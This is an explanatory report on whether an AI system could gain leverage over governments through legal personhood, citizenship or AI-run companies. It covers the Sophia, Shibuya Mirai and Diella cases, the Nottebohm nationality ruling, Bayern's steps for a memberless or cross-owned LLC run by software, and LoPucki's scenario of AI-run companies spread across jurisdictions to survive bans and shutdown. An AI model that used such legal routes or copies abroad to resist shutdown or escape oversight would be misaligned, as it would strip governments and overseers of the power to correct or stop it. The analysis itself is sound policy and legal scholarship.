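# Could an AI system gain leverage over governments through citizenship or legal status in another state?

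## What is the worry, and what do personhood, citizenship and residence mean?

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, such as the right to own property, sign contracts and sue, and the duty to answer a lawsuit. Human beings have it, and so do companies, states, religious bodies and a few rivers. AI systems do not have it, and the law treats them as things that people and companies own or operate. When an AI system causes harm, a court looks for the person or company responsible. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum explored the idea of giving AI systems legal personhood in 1992, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots.

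Much of that earlier discussion was about who should be liable when a machine acts in a way nobody intended. A more recent worry is that one state might give AI systems a legal status that other states do not want them to have, and that those other states would then have to deal with the consequences.

### Harari's question at Davos

The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this worry before an audience of political and business leaders at Davos in January 2026. The World Economic Forum's recording is titled *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), and Digital Watch has a transcript under the same title (2026). The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) dates the talk to Tuesday 20 January.

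Harari described AI systems as immigrants that cross borders at the speed of light, need no visa, and are probably loyal to a corporation or government abroad, most likely in China or the United States. He asked, "Will your country recognize the AI immigrants as legal persons?" He said AIs are obviously not persons in the everyday sense, since they have neither a body nor a mind. But Alphabet (Google's parent company), rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India are already persons under the law. Human executives, shareholders or trustees make decisions for all of these entities. An AI could soon make its own, and so manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a company without human direction.

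Harari then asked, "What if other countries do it?" Suppose the United States, in the name of deregulation, grants personhood to millions of AIs, which start millions of companies. A country that refuses to recognise AI persons would have to decide whether to block those companies. If the AIs invent financial products too complicated for humans to regulate, the country would have to choose between letting the products in and cutting itself off from American finance. Harari told the leaders that in ten years it would be too late to choose, because somebody else would have chosen for them.

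Despite the talk of immigrants, Harari asked only about legal personhood, which is a much weaker status than citizenship. The pressure in his example is commercial. The second country is not obliged to admit the American AI companies, but keeping them out is expensive. That is a kind of leverage, but it is very different from an AI system invoking a foreign passport against the government trying to switch it off.

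Other writers come closer to that stronger version. In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Brakel (2026) expects AI systems with free-speech rights to go to court against even modest safeguards, such as a duty to label AI-generated content, and thinks they might well win some cases. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any grant of rights to AI sets humans on a path towards losing power. According to Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, the physicist Max Tegmark and Harari all fear that rights would get in the way of an off-switch. Alexander and Simon think this fear is mistaken, but they analyse US law, so in their case the state that recognises the AI is also the state that wants to switch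 it off. If those are two different states, many more conditions have to be met before the AI gains any leverage.

### A chain of four steps

Harari did not break the worry into steps. The version with two states seems to need four of them, a reconstruction from his remarks and from ordinary company and international law:

1. A state, the *host state*, gives some legal status to an AI system, or to a company that an AI system runs.
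2. The status carries rights that are useful in a conflict with a government, such as owning money and servers or going to court.
3. Other states recognise the status, or the host state defends it against them.
4. The AI system, or whoever stands behind it, uses the status to resist an *objecting state*, one that wants to restrain it or shut it down.

All four have to hold, so the whole can be no more probable than its weakest step.

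The first step fails if no government is willing. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The poll is some evidence about the United States but very little about other countries, and the chain requires only one willing country.

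The second step fails if the status is ceremonial, or if the host state can cancel it whenever it likes.

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, opposes AI personhood for now. But in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he sees little doubt that a state could give an AI system some kind of legal personality, and he thinks other states would probably recognise it. Such recognition has limited effect. A French court that recognises a Brazilian company accepts that the company exists and can own things and sue, but the company still has to obey French law in France.

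The last step can fail even if the others hold, for instance because the only server running the system is within reach of the objecting state's police. It also doesn't specify who would have the leverage. A developer or the host government could use an AI system's status for its own ends, even if the system had no aims.

### Natural persons, juristic persons and the bundle of rights

Chesterman notes that nearly all legal systems have two forms of legal person. A *natural person* is a human being, who counts as a person simply for being human. A *juristic person* is a non-human entity, most often a company, that the law gives certain rights and duties. (Chesterman uses "juridical"; others write "corporate" or "fictional".) "Legal person" covers both, although in common-law countries it sometimes means only a juristic person, which causes real confusion in debates about AI.

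Alexander and Simon distinguish the two by where their rights come from. A birth certificate records someone who already exists, and a state that withholds it wrongs that person but doesn't stop them from being a person. An entry in a company register creates the company, and the state that made the entry can dissolve the company. Hoel and Aguirre trace the distinction to Pope Innocent IV's 1250 commentary on church law, the traditional source of the term *persona ficta*, or fictional person. On this view, a monastery could hold rights, but they were of a different kind from a human being's because it had no soul. Brakel dates the first modern company with personhood to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company acquired the power to own property, make contracts and sue as a single body.

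Personhood is also a matter of degree. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on the legal theorist Visa Kurki, who describes personhood as a bundle of separate rights, duties, capacities and liabilities that lawmakers can combine differently for different purposes. For example, a company and a river can both be legal persons but have very different rights and duties.

A company such as Alphabet can own property, borrow, trade, hire people and sue, but it cannot vote or marry. Its shareholders normally have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Whether a company has free speech depends on the country. Brakel writes that the "thin" personhood of companies does not include free speech, while Harari lists free speech among the rights of legal persons and describes Alphabet donating to presidential campaigns. Harari's account is closer to the law in the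 United States. Companies there cannot give money directly to federal candidates, but since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010 they have had a constitutional right to spend money on their own political messages.

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to protect it and to settle a long-standing Māori claim. The river holds title to the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own, and it can go to court. Two human guardians act for it, one chosen by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. It has no business to run and no shareholders to protect from liability.

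If a country made an AI system a legal person, the significance would depend mostly on which rights it granted. The rights that matter for the second step of the chain are the power to own money, rent computers and go to court, and any protection against being ended. A juristic person usually has the first three but not the fourth, at least against the state that created it. This is why Alexander and Simon think that only AI systems with *natural* personhood would raise a hard problem about off-switches, and they judge that no current system qualifies for that. But a state that objects to a company created by another state can only ban it from its own market. It has no general power to strike the company off a register abroad.

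### Nationality, citizenship, residence and incorporation

Being a person in law does not make someone a national of any country. A stateless refugee, for example, is a natural person in every legal system but has no nationality.

*Nationality* is the legal bond between a state and a person or company, and other states may have to take it into account. It allows a state to take up the case of one of its nationals against a foreign government. *Citizenship* is the full form of that bond for human beings and includes political rights. A French citizen, for example, can vote for the French president, stand for office and always return to France. Nationality and citizenship usually go together, but people born in American Samoa are typically US nationals without being US citizens. They carry American passports but cannot vote for president, even after moving to California.

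*Residence* is permission to live in or belong to a place. An Indian engineer with a German residence permit may live and work in Germany, but she cannot vote in national elections and her permit can expire. If a third country mistreats her, India would normally take up her case.

*Incorporation* creates a juristic person by registration. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, although its headquarters are in California. A company generally takes the nationality of the state where it incorporates, so registering gives it both personhood and a nationality. Registration is also cheap and, in many places, open to foreigners who never visit. An ordinary company registration could well do more to give an AI system usable rights than a certificate of citizenship with no legislation behind it.

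### Jurisdiction, and a model that runs in several countries

Whether any of these statuses helps against another government depends on how far that government's power reaches. Lawyers call this power *jurisdiction* and divide it into the power to make rules, judge cases and enforce the results. The first two can reach far beyond a state's borders. A state can pass a law against running a certain AI model anywhere in the world, and its courts can find a foreign operator in breach. Enforcement normally stops at the border. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, which concerned a collision between a French steamer and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The objecting state's police can therefore seize a server at home, but they need the host state's consent to seize one on its territory.

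For most companies this limit is tolerable, because factories and staff are hard to move. A trained AI model is much easier to move. It consists of files containing its *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model, and people in several countries can run it at once. Alexander and Simon describe today's language models as one fixed architecture with billions of short-lived instances on separate servers. Brakel points out that an AI system could multiply into thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight. If a government shuts down every copy on its own soil, the copies in other countries keep running.

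A copy of the model on a server in an uncooperative country is out of reach even if the model is not legally a person anywhere. Legal status could still give the system a way to pay for its servers in its own name, and give the host state a legal reason to refuse when a foreign government asks for help. How much those additions matter is a separate question from the problem of copies, and it is easy to blame legal status for problems that copying causes.

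Copies also make it unclear who the person would be. If a host state registers an AI system and someone starts an identical copy in a third country, the copy could be the same person, a new one, or no person at all. Alexander and Simon do not think present language models have the kind of lasting identity that would let anyone hold them to a promise. They find the question easier for a robot that does all its thinking and stores all its memory on its own hardware, with no backup. They also treat the state's power to dissolve a company as an off-switch for AI-run companies. Dissolution would shut down the company but would not delete the weights of the model that ran it.

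### Has the chain started anywhere?

No AI system is publicly known to hold a legal status that would be the first step towards leverage over a government. Blycha, Myint and colleagues write in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) that legal personhood "has not (yet) been ascribed to any AI". The closest exception they find is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that its members govern partly through software on a blockchain. Wyoming has let such organisations form as companies since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a law for them in 2022. In these cases the legal person is the organisation rather than its software, and humans still have to register the organisation.

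In 2017, Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to a robot named Sophia, and Tokyo granted "residency" to a chatbot. Chesterman regards both as publicity stunts.

Legislation could change the legal position fairly soon. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued for "non-human corporations", a plan that Harari opposes. A Delaware bill would create companies that an AI system can run without directors or employees, and it is waiting for the state legislature to return in January 2027, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken. Both plans use company law and would not grant citizenship or residence.

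## Has any AI been made a citizen or resident, and could a state do it?

Public authorities have announced a robot citizen, a chatbot resident and an AI minister. As far as is publicly known, none of the three gained a right it could enforce, such as the right to own money or to go to court.

### Sophia in Saudi Arabia

Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, makes Sophia, a humanoid robot that can hold a simple conversation. In October 2017, Sophia appeared at an investment conference in Riyadh, where the panel's moderator, the American journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, announced that it had received Saudi citizenship. Oman Observer's *Saudi first to grant a robot citizenship* (2017) dates the announcement to a Thursday, while Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Grants First Ever Citizenship to a Robot* dates it to a Wednesday and describes the grant as a "symbolic display" for Neom, a city that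 Saudi Arabia was planning. The Independent's *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to a robot for the first time ever* mentions an official press release. No published decree or naturalisation order for Sophia is known.

Ordinary Saudi law offered no route to citizenship for a robot. In a master's thesis on the case at Iscte, a university in Lisbon, Fernandes compared Sophia's citizenship with the kingdom's nationality rules, which require a foreigner to be an adult, have permanent residence, know Arabic and apply to the authorities. Sophia did not meet these requirements, and nobody applied on its behalf. David Hanson, the head of Hanson Robotics, told Fernandes in 2019 that he had learned of the citizenship from the news the day after the ceremony and had discussed turning it down.

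Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked on Sophia, told Fernandes that Saudi citizenship is "whatever the leaders decide it means at any point in time". The government never said which rights Sophia had, so Fernandes assumes it had none and remained property.

Hanson and Goertzel also said they had met with the government of Malta, which was considering a form of robot citizenship that would pass through a "corporate phase" and a "guardianship phase". Malta does not seem to have passed such a law.

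### Shibuya Mirai in Tokyo

On 4 November 2017 Shibuya, a ward in central Tokyo, gave a "special residence certificate" to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot on the messaging app LINE with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. According to *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017), an AFP news report, the ward wanted residents to feel closer to their local government and to tell officials what they thought. Microsoft helped develop the character.

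The Deccan Herald's version of the AFP report says Mirai was added to a real local registry, which probably overstates what happened. Japan's resident register covers Japanese nationals and, since 2012, foreigners with permission to stay for more than a short period. Municipalities use it for things like health insurance, schooling and electoral rolls. A "special" certificate is separate from this register, and local governments have issued them for publicity. In 2003 a ward in Yokohama gave one to Tama-chan, a bearded seal that had settled in a local river. A Tokyo ward could not have given Mirai much more, because national law controls immigration and nationality.

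### Diella in Albania

Albania's case involves far more law. Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. According to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), the prime minister, Edi Rama, named it in September 2025 as a minister who would tackle corruption, with a brief covering public contracts.

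Diella's legal basis is two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and one appointing his cabinet. Both make Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that when Diella first addressed parliament, Rama gave it the floor and explained that the decree made it one of his own responsibilities.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those parts of the decrees. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), an Albanian report on the judgment, the court found that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not appointed it to the cabinet. A passage of the judgment in *Kushtetuesja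 rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that the program has no separate rights that would make it an independent party in civil or administrative dealings.

The court made these findings while deciding whether it could hear the case. Since Diella held no constitutional office, the court had no appointment to review, and the decrees stayed in force. The court therefore never ruled on whether software could be a minister. Two dissenting judges would have ruled that software cannot, because a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility.

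In general remarks on AI in government, the court also said that using a technological tool cannot create or transfer public powers, and that the official who holds a power stays accountable for how it is used. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports a further requirement that it be possible to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated or compromised its data, so the title of minister gave Diella no protection against being switched off.

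Diella may not be doing much. A year after its appointment, its role in public tenders was still unclear and officials had barely finished drafting the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging at the agency that runs Diella, but they had no sign that anyone had used the platform for it.

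Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, has also gone to court. She says she agreed to appear as a virtual assistant but not as a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that she is claiming €1 million from the government and Rama, and that a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue. She is suing the people and institutions behind Diella, as she would over any other government software.

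### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The most serious official proposal for AI personhood in Europe was about liability for damage, not citizenship. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robots, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots. One was to create, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

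More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought that the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing model of legal personality suited a robot. Under the natural-person model, they wrote, a robot would acquire human rights, such as citizenship. Under the company model, humans would have to represent and direct the robot. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected that companies could use robots with legal personality to shed their own legal and tax liabilities.

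The Commission never proposed the status. An expert group it had set up concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for any harm. In October 2020 the Parliament changed its position and asked for new liability rules that would start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the companies and public bodies that develop, supply or use AI.

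### Each state chooses its own nationals

None of these episodes rules out a state making an AI system a citizen. International law leaves the choice of nationals almost entirely to each state. Article 1 of the 1930 Hague Convention on nationality says that each state decides under its own law who its nationals are. Only about twenty states have joined the convention, but international lawyers generally accept the principle as binding on every state.

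The second half of Article 1 obliges other states to recognise a grant of nationality only if it is consistent with treaties, custom and the generally accepted principles of nationality law. An AI system could therefore be a citizen under the host state's law while other governments continued to treat it as software.

The leading case on that gap is *Nottebohm*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1955. Friedrich Nottebohm was a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a few weeks after the Second World War began, he applied for citizenship of Liechtenstein, where one of his brothers lived. Liechtenstein waived its usual three-year residence requirement, and Nottebohm paid 37,500 Swiss francs in fees and agreed to an annual tax. He lost his German nationality under German law, then returned to Guatemala on his new passport. Guatemala later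 joined the war on the Allied side, and in 1943 it arrested him as an enemy alien and handed him over to the United States, which interned him until 1946. Guatemala also confiscated his property, and Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on his behalf.

The court ruled by eleven votes to three that it could not hear the claim. It said that nationality should rest on a genuine connection between a person and a state. Nottebohm had long and close ties to Guatemala but only weak ones to Liechtenstein. In the court's view, he had changed nationality mainly to become a citizen of a neutral country instead of one at war. The court held only that Guatemala did not have to accept his naturalisation when Liechtenstein took up his case, a step that lawyers call diplomatic protection. It did not say that the naturalisation was invalid inside Liechtenstein.

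Lawyers have criticised this "genuine link" test ever since. Nottebohm had no other nationality left, so the ruling meant that no state could bring a claim for him. Applied strictly, the test could leave millions of people who live far from the country of their passport in the same position. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, left the test out of its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection and treated *Nottebohm* as a decision on unusual facts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Micheletti* (1992) that Spain could not refuse to treat a man as Italian just because he also had Argentine nationality and had last lived in Argentina. But in 2025 the same court held that Malta had broken EU law by selling its citizenship, which came with the right to live anywhere in the Union.

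If an American company trained an AI system and ran it in Virginia, a citizenship certificate from a small island state would be an even weaker link than Nottebohm's. The island state could strengthen the link by requiring the system to run in a local data centre and pay local taxes. If the International Law Commission is right, it would not need to do either. But *Nottebohm* and the criticism of it both concern a human being, and an objecting state could argue that only humans can be citizens.

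That argument is strong but not conclusive, because states have extended nationality beyond humans before. Ships and aircraft have the nationality of the state that registers them, although the law treats them as things for most purposes. Companies have a nationality too, and separate rules govern how other countries treat foreign companies. Widely accepted treaties set out what nationality means for ships and aircraft, but no such treaty exists for AI systems.

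### Would existing nationality laws cover software?

Almost certainly, no AI has been made a citizen or resident. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research and policy group, says that at present every human being has a right to citizenship and AI systems are objects. Nationality laws reflect this. People normally become citizens by birth in the country, descent from a citizen or naturalisation, all of which assume a human life.

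The British Nationality Act 1981, a typical example, gives citizenship to a "person" born in the United Kingdom if one of the parents is a British citizen or settled there. British statutes often use "person" to include companies, but a company has no parents, so it could not qualify by birth. To naturalise, an applicant must be an adult, be of good character, know the language and usually have lived in the country for several years. An AI system might meet the language requirement but probably not the others.

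A lawyer could ask a court to read the words more broadly. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried something similar in patent law when he named his AI system DABUS as an inventor. A US federal appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be a natural person, and the UK Supreme Court held the same in 2023. In 2021, South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine whether applications have merit. An official could conceivably register an AI system as a resident or citizen by approving a form without checking it closely, but the registration could be challenged as soon as anyone relied on it.

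Many countries also allow a minister or head of state to grant citizenship as a special favour, for example to athletes or investors. This power can waive years of required residence, as it did for Nottebohm, or a language test. It doesn't obviously allow an official to naturalise something that isn't a legal person. In an absolute monarchy such as Saudi Arabia, the king could probably change the law in the same decree that grants citizenship.

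A residence permit would not be much easier for an AI to get than citizenship, since immigration law is about human beings who enter and stay in a country. Estonia has offered "e-residency" since 2014, which gives foreigners a digital identity and lets them run an Estonian company from abroad. An AI could not apply, because applicants must be human beings who supply fingerprints, and the status includes no right to live in Estonia.

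### What a host state would have to enact

A state could declare an AI system a citizen in a short statute. To make the citizenship usable, the statute would have to settle several things that nationality law never has to settle for humans. No country has published a model statute, so what follows is inferred from how citizenship works for people and how incorporation works for companies.

A statute granting citizenship to an AI system would first have to make the system a legal person, because citizenship is worth little without the ability to own property or appear in court. It would have to define whether that person is a set of weights, a single running copy, a particular machine, an entry in a register or something else. Someone would need the authority to sign documents and receive court papers for the system, unless the law let it do this itself. The legislature would then have to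 decide which of the ordinary rights and duties of citizens applied, since some, such as military service or the right to enter the country, make little sense for software.

The statute would also have to say how the citizenship ends. Citizenship is often harder to remove than a company's registration. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids the state to take away anyone's German citizenship against their will if that would leave them stateless. A host state that gave an AI system full citizenship under a similar rule might be unable to revoke it. The statute could give the government the power to revoke it, but the system's status would then depend on the goodwill of whoever was in office.

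### A citizen that can be copied

The statute's hardest problem would probably be how to treat copies of an AI system. Brakel points out that "one person, one vote" only works if nobody can mass-produce persons. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, thinks votes for systems that can copy themselves would make human votes meaningless. If every running copy counted as a citizen with a vote, anyone with enough computers could run more copies than the roughly 270,000 voters registered for Iceland's 2024 election. The copies would also have the same training, so a developer could shift all their votes at once by adjusting the model.

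Citizenship by descent would make this worse. In most countries, a citizen's child is automatically a citizen. If the law treated a copy of an AI as its child, each AI citizen could create more citizens without any further decision by the state.

A host state could instead treat all the copies as one citizen with one vote. But copies of the same model behave differently when they have different instructions and memories, so two of them might try to cast that vote for different candidates or sign contradictory contracts. The state would have to decide which copy can act for the citizen and whether the others are liable for the citizen's debts.

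Tying citizenship to one physical machine would be simpler, and it would suit the self-contained robot Alexander and Simon have in mind. That citizen would also be the easiest to switch off, because a government would only have to seize one machine. A government would have much more trouble stopping a model with copies in ten countries, but describing that model as one citizen would also be much harder.

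The simplest way for a state to solve the voting problem is to deny AI citizens the vote. Children are citizens who cannot vote, and a legislature could apply the same restriction to AI citizens permanently. An AI system in conflict with a foreign government would lose little, since one vote in the host state would hardly help it. Votes would matter mainly if AI citizens became numerous enough to decide the host state's elections, because they could then choose a government that would never revoke their status.

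## Can an AI already get legal status by running a company?

Some legal scholars think an AI system can already use a company's legal personality almost as if it were its own. Registering a company takes a form and a fee, whereas making an AI system a citizen would take a new law. If the scholars are right, the first step of the chain doesn't require a government's agreement, because a state could register an AI-run company without knowing that an AI runs it.

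The software itself would still be property, but it would decide what the company does with its money and its rights.

### Bayern's four steps

The idea comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagined a program that runs a network of vending machines. It takes payment in bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks, and pays people to install and restock the machines. The program would need to act through a legal person to own the machines and enforce its contracts.

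Bayern's candidate is the limited liability company, or LLC, a common American business form. Its owners are called members. A private contract, the *operating agreement*, sets out how the company makes decisions, and American law lets members write almost anything into it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A human founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
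2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any hardware and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The system doesn't have to be intelligent. Yampolskiy notes that a few "if" rules for buying and selling shares would be enough. The system needs some way to respond to lawsuits, though, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

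The third step is harder with today's leading AI models because their developers rent them out over the internet instead of selling them. The developer could cut off the company's access at any time. If a model's weights are free to download, the company could own a copy.

### Can a company exist without members?

The fourth step is the controversial one. Many American states base their LLC laws on a uniform act drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for the states. Under this act, the events that dissolve a company include "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

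Bayern thinks the founder can override the 90-day rule in the operating agreement. The act lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and this one is not on the list. The official comment to the 2013 version also supports this view because it treats the grounds for dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators.

Some states have their own wording. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, relies on New York's law, which allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Under a similar clause in Nevada (Public.Law, *NRS 86.491*), the company avoids dissolution if the last member's personal representative, such as an executor, agrees within that period to continue it and to the admission of a new member. The period therefore seems meant for finding a successor, and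 a court could well decide that an agreement setting it at a thousand years defeats the clause's purpose.

Virginia's law supports Bayern's argument better. It allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member who leaves. But lawmakers who allowed companies without members usually had temporary situations in mind, such as a "shelf" company that a lawyer registers in advance and keeps until a client needs it.

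### Two companies that own each other

A variant avoids leaving a company without a member. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives both an operating agreement that hands decisions to the software. The founder then makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, as the law requires, but neither has a human member.

LoPucki, a law professor who was then at UCLA, thinks AI-run companies are dangerous and wants governments to be able to prevent them. Even so, LoPucki (2018) accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* that the pair of companies would work, while calling Bayern's reading of the rules on memberless companies questionable.

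Bayern also shows that a company can have human members who cannot interfere. Its founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and require 990 of them to agree before anyone can overrule the software. The founder could also pay 20 of them a little more to promise always to vote no.

### Scherer's critique, and the lack of a ruling

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer made the most detailed case against Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that courts would not accept a company that has permanently lost its members. New York law defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company without members stops being an LLC. He also thought courts would reject Bayern's reading as absurd, because legislators had never meant to let software govern a company on its own.

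Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same law provides for periods when a company has no members. The definition therefore doesn't determine how long such a period may last. He adds that dissolution only starts a winding-up period, which can take years and during which the company can still own property and sue.

Bayern's answer to the charge of absurdity is more practical. Suppose an AI-run company buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that an AI runs the company. He asks what legal wrong they have suffered, and what a court would do with the house if it dissolved the company. He expects judges to be reluctant to undo ordinary transactions that have harmed nobody.

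Bayern's argument about definitions is the stronger one. His house example is less helpful for a conflict with a government, because the plaintiff would be a government rather than a neighbour with a vague grievance. An American state can ask its courts to dissolve a company that abuses its powers, and Bayern accepts that AI-run companies would remain subject to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state. A judge who would leave a harmless homeowner alone might read the same statute differently if the company were resisting a safety order. A foreign government, however, would probably need the help of the state that registered the company.

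No court is known to have ruled on either version of Bayern's construction. The nearest cases concern blockchain-based decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. In 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which had not registered as a company, after nobody appeared to defend it. The court treated the DAO as an association that could be sued, but didn't have to decide whether software could run a company alone.

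### Why such companies might suit wrongdoers

Bayern sees few dangers in AI-run companies because an AI system with one willing human partner can already do everything such companies would make possible. LoPucki thinks removing the human makes a large difference. He expects companies controlled by software without human participation, which he calls *algorithmic entities*, to do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people.

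One advantage is that an algorithmic entity risks only the money and equipment it uses, whereas the threat of prison or the disapproval of friends and family can stop a human director from following a criminal plan. LoPucki also expects an algorithmic entity to be more ruthless, because it won't take its victims' interests into account unless someone has designed it to.

An AI system's ability to copy itself is another advantage. It could register similar companies in three countries and put a copy of itself in charge of each, so that a court order against one would not affect the others. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban such companies. If a system had a company in all ten, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one company survived would be about 65%, but it would be lower if governments followed one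 another in banning them.

A company would give the AI access to the legal economy. LoPucki gives the example of a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. It can commit the crime without a company, but it would struggle to lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pretend to be human, but using a false identity is itself a crime, and the deception tends to be exposed when someone asks to meet in person. A company is a lawful identity, and different employees can represent it over time without seeming odd.

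LoPucki suggests several reasons a human would set up such a company and then give up control. A terrorist might want it to raise money, and a dying millionaire might want it to pursue a cause after his death. Others might do it out of curiosity, or to avoid responsibility for what the software did later.

These arguments are hypothetical, and LoPucki had no real case to cite. Criminals already hide behind ordinary shell companies, but with an AI-run company there would be no one to arrest. Governments could still seize the company's servers and money wherever they could find them.

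### Competition for registrations

LoPucki doubted that governments would close this route, because they earn money from registering companies. A company can operate almost anywhere while the law of the place where it registered governs its internal affairs, so founders can choose the rules they prefer. Company fees and taxes brought in about a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s, and a small state that depends on such income has good reason to keep its rules permissive. If one state banned AI-run companies, existing ones could move their registration elsewhere without moving their operations.

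When LoPucki wrote, Arizona charged $50 to register an LLC, and Delaware would register a company within an hour for $1,000.

To find out how much human involvement Delaware required, LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation. Delaware normally expects a corporation to have a board of human directors, but its law lets the founding document provide otherwise. The state accepted LoPucki's document, which abolished the board and put another company, BA 230 LLC, in charge. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, holds instead that a corporation's managers must be human, although other kinds of firm may have legal persons as managers. LoPucki's experiment doesn't settle the matter, since a registry can accept a document that a court would later reject.

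### What the blockchain laws require of humans

Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, found that several American states had recently changed their business law to accommodate companies that run on code. Vermont, for example, has allowed LLCs to use blockchain technology for all or part of their governance since 2018.

A Wyoming DAO registers as a type of LLC. It must have at least one member and a registered agent in Wyoming to receive its legal documents. Members can leave management partly to *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed rules automatically, but those programs must be updatable. A DAO that takes no action for a year faces dissolution. A member can be another company, so the law doesn't obviously exclude Bayern's pair of companies. In 2024, Wyoming added a separate form for non-profit DAOs, which requires at least 100 members.

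An AI system cannot simply become a member of a Wyoming DAO, because members must be legal persons. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that a legal clinic at the school has explored whether an AI could still act as a DAO's managing member or hold its own share.

In the Marshall Islands, a DAO can also be an LLC that uses smart contracts for its governance, and it too needs a local agent. Registration generally involves more contact with identifiable people than in Wyoming. Applicants have to prove their identity, and so does anyone with a large share of the votes, usually a quarter or more. A DAO with widely spread voting power may therefore have few people to identify after registration.

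The *Rhode Island Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act*, a bill that Representative Stephen Casey introduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly in February 2026, would require a registered agent in the state, voting rules for members and an annual report on the organisation's governance and any technical changes. Members could dissolve the organisation by a vote on the blockchain. The bill does not define who can be a member or require any member to be human, but organisations that join a state-supervised testing programme would have to follow federal rules against money laundering, including identity checks on customers.

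These laws help groups of people who want to make decisions through software. They could also make an AI-run company look less unusual to a judge.

### Registered agents, banks and human fronts

Even if an AI-run company is technically lawful, it still has to deal with registries and banks that expect a human. In 2025, according to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. One rule requires every LLC to give its registered agent the name of a human contact. Delaware's bill on AI-run companies and Argentina's plan would both create an official route in place of such workarounds.

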